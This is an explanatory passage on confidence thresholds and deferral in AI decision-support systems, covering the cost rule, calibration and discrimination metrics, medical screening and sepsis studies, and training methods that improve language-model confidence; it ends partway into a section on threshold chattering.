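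Suppose there are 99 examples and the chosen rate is 90%. The designers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among the 99 right answers. If the new case comes from the same population, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 gaps below, between and above those scores. Ninety of the gaps lie above the threshold, so the set contains the right answer 90% of the time. This rate is an average over many cases, not a guarantee for any particular one, and it no longer holds if the ship sails into traffic unlike the examples.

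### Acting, abstaining and deferring

When the confidence score is above the threshold, the system acts, which for an advisory system means showing its recommendation. When the score is below the threshold, the system either abstains and shows nothing, or defers and passes the case to a person or a stronger model. On a ship's bridge, the officer already makes the decision, so deferral means that the officer works out the manoeuvre without a recommendation.

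Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective accuracy, the share of those cases in which it is right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system faces 1,000 encounters. Its confidence is 0.95 in 500 of them, 0.80 in 300 and 0.50 in 200.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong recommendations displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
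| None | 100% | 81.5% | 185 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 89.4% | 85 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95.0% | 25 |

The model is no better in the last row than in the first. The higher threshold withholds 160 wrong recommendations, but also 340 right ones. How much accuracy improves depends on how well the scores separate right recommendations from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave accuracy at about 81.5%.

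### The cost rule

How high the threshold should be depends on what errors and deferrals cost. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition in 1970. Let c be the confidence, E the cost of an error and D the cost of deferring. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is (1 − c) × E. It should defer when

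(1 − c) × E > D

which is the same as

c < 1 − D/E

Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 5 to deferring, because it takes up the officer's attention. In a narrow channel, where a wrong turn could put the ship aground, an error has a penalty of 100, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. In open water, where a wrong turn wastes some time and fuel, an error has a penalty of 10 and the threshold is 0.50. If the adviser's confidence is 0.82, the expected penalty from an error is 18 in the channel and 1.8 in open water, so it should defer in the channel and display its recommendation in open water.

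The confidence is the same in the channel and in open water, and it may be perfectly calibrated in both. A calibrated score gives the probability of an error but not how much harm it would do, so the trigger needs that information from another source, such as the depth of the water or the time to the closest approach. The fixed threshold of 0.7 in the ship example is too low for the channel and too high for open water.

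The simple rule assumes that whoever receives the case gets it right. If the officer is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from deferring is D + hE, and the threshold falls to 1 − h − D/E. With h = 0.1, the threshold in the channel drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Samani and Atkeson state the general principle that a model should hand over a decision when the person's expected improvement on its choice outweighs the cost and delay of the transfer. Delay matters more as the decision point approaches. If the officer has so little time that D rises from 5 to 30, the threshold in the channel falls from 0.95 to 0.70 for an officer who never makes a mistake.

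Deferral can be almost worthless when the second opinion is weak. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of them invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one valid plan. Using it as a check would take 100 checks to stop seven bad plans, and would also lose one good plan. Even ignoring the lost plan, that is worthwhile only if carrying out a bad plan is worse than running about 14 checks.

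### An act-or-hold gate for an assistive device

Gaus and colleagues designed their trigger for a device that supports people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device should suppress involuntary movement without hindering intended movement, so it needs to predict what the user is about to do. It acts directly on the body rather than giving advice, but its trigger is a clear example of a confidence threshold.

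The researchers trained a small neural network on EGTEA Gaze+, which contains recordings of 32 people working in a kitchen. The network predicts which of 21 kinds of action, such as cutting or pouring, comes next. It uses two seconds of data on gaze, hands and surroundings, ending half a second before the action. Its top prediction was right 40% of the time when tested on people whose recordings the researchers had not used in training.

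Its raw confidence was far too high. The expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, was 0.403. With an accuracy of 0.40, this implies an average confidence of about 0.8. The researchers then used separate data to fit two corrections. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, reduced the ECE to 0.071. In the ship example, dividing the doubled raw scores by 2 would bring the confidence back down from 0.98 to 0.82. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy, reduced the ECE to 0.039. Neither method noticeably changed the network's accuracy.

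The gate acts when the corrected confidence is at least a threshold τ and otherwise holds, so the device follows the user's movement without assisting. If confidence above τ differs from actual accuracy by at most ε, then

share of actions that are right ≥ average confidence when acting − ε ≥ τ − ε

With τ = 0.80 and ε = 0.04, at least 76% of the assisted actions would be right. However, the measured ECE of 0.039 can't be used directly as ε, because it averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all levels of confidence. The bound depends on the largest gap above the threshold, where there may be few predictions to measure it with.

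The researchers tested the gate by replaying the recordings through it. At a threshold of 0.5, 62% of its actions were right with raw scores and 80% with scores corrected by temperature scaling. They call this a 47% improvement, which matches the relative fall in the error rate, from 38% to 20%. The relative rise in the share of right actions was 29%. The corrected gate also acted less than half as often, so a higher threshold on the raw scores might have achieved some of the same gain. Correcting the scores is most useful because it lets a designer set the threshold by calculation. If the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.95, a score of 0.95 needs to mean a 95% chance that the action is right.

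This device does little harm when it holds back. Gaus and colleagues argue that a wrong assist could destabilise the user, while a missed one leaves the user moving without help. A collision adviser's silence, however, can do as much harm as a wrong recommendation. The results also come from recordings of smooth kitchen movements, with no device attached and no data from people with tremor or ataxia.

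### Deferral between language models

ReDAct, a system built by Piatrashyn and colleagues, applies a confidence trigger to language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A small, cheap model proposes each action. If the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model works out the step from scratch, and its action replaces the proposed one. ReDAct therefore tests deferral in a system that acts, with no person involved.

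To find out which score to use, the researchers ran 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as right or wrong. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A random score would get 0.5. Depending on the score, AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for uncertainty about the chosen action and 0.60 to 0.68 for uncertainty about the reasoning before it. Even the best score would therefore give the right step higher uncertainty in 29% of such pairs.

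The researchers set the threshold so that the large model would be called about five times per task, and compared the results with those from deferring at random moments. The table shows one pairing of models on 400 tasks, with perplexity as the score.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random deferral | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Deferral by uncertainty | 79.0% | $15.39 |
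| Large model only (Qwen3-480B) | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Deferring about 15% of the steps was enough to match the large model's performance at less than a third of the cost. But random deferral achieved 7.7 of the 10.7 percentage points of improvement. Deferral by uncertainty gained 3 points more, a difference within the margin of error for this pairing, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that it also did better than random deferral with other models and in a second simulation.

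In ALFWorld, the large model took over mostly late in a task. The small model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on, so the large model tended to take over after things had started to go wrong. ReDAct also based the threshold on a budget for calls to the large model, not on how serious an error would be, so it treats an uncertain step that wastes a move the same as one that ruins the task.

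### Breast screening with risk scores

Hospitals have tested score-based triggers on a much larger scale, but many medical scores measure risk instead of confidence. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, so a trigger that uses it is an environmental-state trigger, like one based on the probability of a collision.

In the Swedish trial MASAI, an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read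 every examination without AI.

In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in women with a score of 10. Screening detects roughly 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 5 of those would be among the 100 women with the highest scores. Cancer is therefore unlikely even at a score of 10, but a second reading is worthwhile because missing a cancer is far worse than reading a scan twice, which is the cost rule with a very high E.

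For most scans, high risk is the same as low confidence in "no cancer". The two differ when a tumour is obvious. The model may then be almost certain of cancer, so a trigger that defers only when confidence is low would not defer the scan. MASAI still assigned such scans to two radiologists.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of German screening centres that used software with two thresholds. The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 for suspicion of cancer. It tags the least suspicious examinations, just under 60% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it activates a "safety net", an alert that shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to take a second look if they have judged the scan to be unsuspicious. Between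 the thresholds, the software gives no prediction, so the rule uses the suspicion score as a measure of confidence.

The table combines the PRAIM results with MASAI results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

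| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | Awaiting follow-up | Awaiting follow-up |

MASAI is the stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was not significantly lower with AI, but it met the trial's test for being no worse. The trial doesn't show how much the trigger contributed on its own, because the radiologists with AI had the scores and the marks as well as the new reading rule.

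PRAIM included 461,818 women, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some preferred it for scans already tagged as normal. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, the company that makes the software, corrected for this statistically. In the AI group, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them and found 204 cancers as a result. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal. A system that cleared such scans automatically would have missed those 20.

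A software update can change which cases set off a trigger, even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI model on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%, so a trigger set at 10 would fire for more of these cancers after the update.

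### A sepsis model that can return "indeterminate"

COMPOSER is an advisory system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses laboratory results, vital signs and other patient data to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. Before it gives this risk score, a separate conformal module checks whether the case resembles those in the model's training data. The system is designed to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate", for example when data are wrong or missing. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) developed and tested COMPOSER with data from 515,720 patients in two US healthcare systems, and describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

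COMPOSER checks whether an input is novel. It uses conformal prediction to decide whether to give a risk score at all, whereas KnowNo uses it to decide which answers remain plausible. When COMPOSER withholds a score, it shows "indeterminate", so a nurse knows that the system has not judged the patient to be safe. This avoids the fault in the Airbus stall warning, which stopped sounding when its readings became invalid.

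*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego, where it sent alerts to nurses. The study compared patients with sepsis treated before and after COMPOSER was introduced, 6,217 in total. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes in care during the period could explain part of the fall. It also did not separate the effect of the "indeterminate" label from that of the alerts.

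The same paper describes an extension that adds a trigger for uncertainty. When the risk score falls in a middle range where alerts are rarely right, a language model assesses whether sepsis or another condition, such as heart failure or influenza, better explains the symptoms. The extended system thus distinguishes between patients at high risk, those whose data are unfamiliar and those whose risk is unclear.

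### What clinicians want from a confidence threshold

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about AI systems that would prescribe drugs on their own but pass a case to a clinician when their confidence was low. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing without such a mechanism. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how safe the mechanism would be compared with a system that never passes cases to a clinician. The average rating was 3.71 with calibrated confidence and 2.06 with uncalibrated confidence. The second rating is below the midpoint, so on average the respondents considered an uncalibrated trigger less safe than none.

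They also wanted different information depending on why the model was unsure. When the evidence supported several treatments equally well, 71% preferred to see the competing options. When the model had seen too few similar patients, only 37% did, and 47% wanted the clinical data without a recommendation. A single confidence score isn't enough to choose between these displays, because it can be equally low for either reason.

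The survey measured opinions about hypothetical systems, and most respondents came from a single hospital system. Even with escalation as an option, few supported autonomous prescribing. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. No single option for who should set the threshold won a majority. Together, regulators, independent clinical boards and other organisation-level bodies were chosen by about 60% of respondents, while 5% chose the companies that make the AI.

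## Does a model's confidence show when its advice is wrong?

A confidence trigger can catch a wrong recommendation only if the model's confidence in it is low. That depends on the confidence score's calibration and discrimination. Researchers measure the two separately because a score can have one without the other.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

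ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the ship's adviser has made 1,000 recommendations and experts have judged each of them afterwards.

| Average confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
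| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.065, and the adviser is overconfident in every confidence bin. If a designer sets the confidence threshold at 0.95, expecting one displayed recommendation in 20 to be wrong, one in 10 will actually be wrong.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, calculated from the same scores.

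### Discrimination and AUROC

AUROC, the measure of discrimination that Piatrashyn and colleagues used for ReDAct, compares every right answer with every wrong one. It is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

Pairing each of the adviser's 760 right recommendations with each of its 240 wrong ones gives 182,400 pairs. The right recommendation has higher confidence in 106,500 pairs, and the two are equal in 51,400. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (106,500 + 25,700) / 182,400, or 0.72. If AUROC were below 0.5, wrong recommendations would tend to have higher confidence than right ones, and a trigger that defers at low confidence would mostly withhold good advice.

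AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If the adviser's developers halved every confidence value, AUROC would stay at 0.72 while the ECE rose sharply. AUROC also doesn't show where to put the threshold, or whether the score separates right from wrong advice early enough in a task to be useful.

### A calibrated score that is useless, and a miscalibrated one that is useful

Imagine two advisers that each face the same 1,000 encounters and are each right in 700 of them.

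| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 in every case | 0.99 in 650 cases (630 right), 0.90 in 350 cases (70 right) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Effect of the threshold | Displays all 300 wrong recommendations, or displays nothing | At 0.95, displays 650 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong |

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same in every encounter. Under the cost rule, it would display every recommendation in open water, where the threshold was 0.50, and none in the narrow channel, where the threshold was 0.95. That is reasonable on average, but the switch between displaying and withholding recommendations would depend entirely on the surroundings.

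When adviser B gives its lower score, 0.90, it is right 20% of the time. A designer who trusted the scores and set a threshold of 0.85 would display all 300 wrong recommendations. Testing B first on cases with known outcomes would lead the designer to set the threshold at 0.95, which would withhold 280 of them.

The Brier score is meant to cover both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Ghosh and colleagues use a standard way of splitting it into three parts:

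Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers at each confidence level differs from the overall share, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both advisers. The Brier score (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for A and 0.172 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.247 for B. Lower is better, so A also beats B on this measure, although A's confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If B's developers replaced its confidence values of 0.99 and 0.90 with 0.97 and 0.20, its Brier score would fall to about 0.075.

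A model can be made to behave like adviser A by replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy, which brings the ECE to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this "absurd". Some real models also give nearly constant scores. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, researchers asked three general-purpose models to look for fractures in X-rays of children's wrists and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its average was 90.0 both when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-4o's average was higher when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1).

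### Jev: errors of its own and errors from its input

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on which errors confidence can reveal. Jev, a product of TypeSafe AI, is a decision model. It reads a description of the current state, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in about 0.2 seconds. It does this in a single forward pass, so the input runs through the network once and the model writes out no reasoning. Its makers intend it for software agents, which are systems that act, but its output has the same form as that of the ship's adviser. The study also tested 23 set-ups of openly available models that work in a similar way.

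The first tests used synthetic logs for which a program had computed the right answers. Each log listed, day by day, the projects a user joined and left, mixed with similar entries about other users. Jev could always report what had happened on a given day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. When asked which projects the user belonged to at the end, it made mistakes as soon as the answer depended on two changes, and with 16 changes its accuracy was between 53% and 80%. The entries about other users caused these mistakes, since Jev answered every question correctly when they were removed.

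Adding a correct one-line summary of the user's current projects eliminated Jev's errors. When the summary was out of date and left out the last change, Jev chose the out-of-date answer in 61% to 100% of the cases that offered it, depending on the log, although it also had the full log, which contradicted the summary.

The table compares Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that can answer in one pass or after writing out its reasoning. The figures are for logs of up to 8,000 tokens.

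| Task | Jev | Qwen, one pass | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current projects after two or more changes | 84% | 77% | 96% |
| Current projects, with an out-of-date summary | 58% | 42% | 83% |
| Accepts a correct summary | 92% | 51% | 99% |
| Rejects an out-of-date summary | 70% | 74% | 95% |

Jev's confidence was a good guide to the errors it made itself when working from the log alone, with an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.03. After an out-of-date summary, AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. In logs with only two changes it was 0.26, so a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one in about three pairs out of four. The other models showed the same pattern. On logs of up to 4,000 tokens, AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 for the models' own errors and from 0.18 to 0.66 after an out-of-date summary. For 7 of the 11 models compared, AUROC after an out-of-date summary was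 below chance.

### Why confidence misses a wrong input

A model computes its confidence from its input. Suppose the ship's tracking computer lists a vessel as heading west, but the vessel turned north two minutes ago and the track has not been updated. The adviser receives the same input as if the vessel had not turned, so it gives the same recommendation with the same confidence, say 0.95, even though the recommendation is right only if the vessel is still heading west. Neither a confidence threshold nor a recalculated score can separate the two cases. The adviser needs information from outside that input, such as a fresh radar bearing or the age of the track.

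Jev's situation was less extreme, because the log that contradicted the summary was part of its input. Qwen found the error in 95% of cases when it reasoned in writing, so Jev's failure is partly a limit of one-pass models. The summary probably also explains the high confidence. It states an answer that matches one of the options, so a model that copies it tends to put most of its probability on that option. A model that gives weight to both the log and the summary is more likely to divide its probability between two answers, even when it chooses the right one.

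### Offering the model a way to hand off

Yang and colleagues also gave the models an extra option stating that the question could not be answered reliably and should go to a stronger model. They tried it on 738 realistic decisions, including medical research questions and requests from bank customers. Jev was right on 94.6% of them. It did best where one forward pass of Qwen was enough (97.5%) and much worse where Qwen had to reason (74%). These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 93 items whose official answers they considered disputed, and Qwen got most of those wrong even with reasoning.

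Jev handed off 1.6% of the 738 decisions, including only 3 of its 40 errors. On the synthetic logs, it handed off 3 of its 145 wrong answers. On the realistic decisions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its handoffs did, with an AUROC of 0.94. If a simple confidence threshold had handed off the same share of decisions, Jev would have been right on 95.5% of the rest, compared with 94.5% when Jev chose which decisions to hand off.

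The researchers then trained three of the open models to use the option. They split the training questions in half, trained a model on one half, and marked the questions it got wrong in the other half as ones to hand off. For one model, Kev-4B, the share of errors handed off rose from 23% to 47%. A threshold that handed off the same number of cases still did slightly better. On the synthetic logs, the trained models handed off 30% to 40% of their own errors but only 3% to 9% of the errors caused by an out-of-date summary. The training had taught them which questions were too hard, but an out-of-date summary does not make a question look hard.

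Each decision in these tests was independent of the others. In a working system, later steps often use summaries produced in earlier steps, so one unnoticed error could spread. The tests do not measure how often that happens.

### Measurements in medicine, law and finance

Jev's confidence in its answers was unusually informative. Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to choose from a few high values. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four systems answered 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licence examination and rated their confidence, with 8 or more counted as high. Together they gave 224 wrong answers, 206 of them with high confidence. A trigger that deferred when confidence was below 8 would have caught the other 18.

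*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a similar pattern for models that explain radiology reports to patients. Grok rated its confidence at 10, the maximum, for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84%. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, so stated confidence is too weak a guide for deciding which explanations a doctor should check.

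The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are usually a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on 2,487 medical examination questions from MedQA and found lower (better) Brier scores with token probabilities for every model. The gain was small for the best model, GPT-4o, which scored 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Among the weaker models, scores reached 0.35 with token probabilities and 0.42 with stated confidence.

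*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It uses 347,496 answers from six openly available models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, to questions on medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge. Most of the confidence-estimation methods use a small separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right. The table shows averages over all six models and six test datasets.

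| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.639 |
| The model's internal activations (best-calibrated method) | 0.150 | 0.653 |
| The text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| The text of the reasoning, divided into steps | 0.148 | 0.670 |

Even at the best AUROC, 0.672, a wrong answer would have higher confidence than a correct one in about a third of pairs containing one of each. No method was best on both measures.

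It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest current models, which are larger and newer. In the MedQA study, larger models were clearly better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found no such trend in eight open models that answer questions about medical images. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. From the 2-billion- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points.

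### When conditions change

A score that was well calibrated in tests may no longer be in new conditions, such as when the ship's adviser moves from open sea to a crowded river. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results give some idea of the effect, because they trained and tested on different datasets. Their medical training questions came from MedQA and their medical test questions from MedMCQA. For nearly every method, accuracy on MedMCQA hardly rose with confidence. The change of dataset may not be the only reason, since the MedMCQA questions may also be harder to judge.

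A threshold can fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues set one to hand off about 15% of cases on two collections of questions, then applied it to a third. With the Kev models, it handed off between 9% and 32% of cases there. For another model, JevK5-4B, the threshold was below 0.5. It caught only 2% of the errors because the third collection consisted of yes-or-no questions, where the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. The trained hand-off option caught 71% of those errors, and it handed off between 6% and 25% of cases on every collection without adjustment. It is therefore the safer choice for a developer with no labelled cases from the new setting.

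The wording of a request can change the confidence a model states. Ghosh and colleagues measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models on the same questions in three ways. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels such as "certain" or "mostly guessing". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The results should have risen and fallen together if they measured the same thing, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance.

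The third version also tests consistency. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − 2(1 − c), which is positive when c is above two thirds, so a model with a confidence of 90 or more should never pass. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of responses to the first version, but passed on 27% of those questions in the third. Rewording the instruction that asks for confidence may therefore change when the trigger fires, even if the threshold stays the same.

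### Training on human preferences

After the initial training, developers usually adjust a language model by showing people pairs of answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that sound certain, the model will sound more confident whether or not it is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this later stage of training and noticeably worse calibrated after it. That result covers one older model and does not separate the effect of human preferences from the effects of other parts of the later training. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter model before and after such training, but had to abandon the comparison because the earlier version almost always used just two of the five confidence labels.

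Rewarding models only for correct final answers may also make them overconfident. Many reasoning models are trained this way, and a confident wrong answer then scores no worse than a hesitant one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with such a reward. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on general questions.

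### Recalibration

The simplest remedy is to correct the confidence scores afterwards, as Gaus and colleagues did for their assistive device. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. For medium-sized models that stated their confidence, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. Changing how the models were asked for their confidence reduced the error much less.

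Recalibration did not change AUROC. The fitted curve always rises, so the answers stay in the same order, and a wrong answer that scored above a right one still does. Recalibration would help Adviser B greatly, because its scores already separate good advice from bad, but it would help most of the medical image models less. On questions with fixed answers, three of the medium-sized models had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.66, so their corrected scores bunch around average accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the same effect with temperature scaling, where the fitted correction lowered confidence on all questions alike.

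To improve discrimination, the developer has to add information. Byun and colleagues altered the image and observed how the answer changed, which gave them a measure of whether the answer was based on the image. Combining this measure with confidence raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average. Because the measure comes from the same image, it would not reveal that a hospital had attached the wrong patient's scan.

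Byun and colleagues fitted and tested the corrections on different parts of the same datasets, so their results do not show whether the gain lasts in another hospital. The gain may not last if conditions change. For example, if adviser B becomes right in only 80% of the cases with a raw score of 0.99, the old curve still converts that score to 0.97. The developer then has to collect new cases with known outcomes and fit the curve again. Collecting such cases is harder for a collision adviser than for a medical test, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different turn.

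### Repeated sampling

Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question and use their level of agreement as the confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared this with stated confidence on 842 questions, sampling ten answers to each. Agreement had a higher ECE (0.068 versus 0.033), but it had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 versus 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it shared adviser A's defect: after calibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy, and in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset it never exceeded 0.50.

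Sampling works better than stated confidence for some models but not for all. Byun and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question and tested how well agreement among them separated correct answers from wrong ones. For InternVL3-8B on open questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, stated confidence did better, at 0.71 compared with 0.64. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that strong models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident even when confidence was measured by agreement, on clinical problems designed to expose inflexible reasoning.

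Agreement shows whether a model is consistent. If it makes the same mistake every time, all 20 answers agree and the confidence is 1. An out-of-date track of the ship would cause this, because every sample would start from the same wrong course.

### Training with proper scoring rules

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence in the first place. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The Brier score is one. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected penalty is

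p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, so the model does best by stating c = p. In the RLCR method, the model receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty in both cases. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, but only −0.04 at a confidence of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues found that, before training, the models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Because a model learns from the answers it produces during training, low values rarely had a chance to earn a reward. CalibSFT adds an earlier stage in which the model learns from examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The researchers draw 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and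 0 if wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 0.70 for a right answer and 0.20 for a wrong one.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained only on mathematics. Each figure is an average over eight datasets.

| Additional training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
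| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Unlike recalibration, this training improved both calibration and discrimination. The calibration gain carried over to general questions, although ECE there was still 0.182, more than twice its value on mathematics. The discrimination gain carried over much less, with AUROC rising by 14 percentage points on mathematics but by under 6 on general questions. The preparatory stage alone reduced AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612.

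Training also does little to make a model's confidence informative on questions that are too hard for it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested a trained model and several other methods on medical image questions. On a set where accuracy was about 20%, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every method, so a confidence trigger would have done no better than deferring at random.

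## Which triggers make a system switch back and forth?

A trigger chatters when its signal crosses the threshold repeatedly, so the system keeps entering and leaving the same mode. The ship's adviser avoids this between alert and routine because it returns to routine only when the other vessel has passed. Suppose it instead used one limit, a predicted passing distance (DCPA) of 1 nautical mile, for both changes. For a vessel due to pass at almost exactly that distance, small radar errors would move the DCPA between 0.98 and 1.02, and the tone would start and stop although nothing on the water had changed. The confidence trigger has the same weakness if its threshold of 0.7 applies in both directions.

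### How often a noisy signal crosses its threshold

Suppose a signal fluctuates around a constant mean in a Gaussian (bell-curve) pattern, and the threshold lies at that mean. The chance that the signal crosses the threshold between one reading and the next depends only on r, the correlation between successive readings:

chance of a crossing per step = arccos(r) / π

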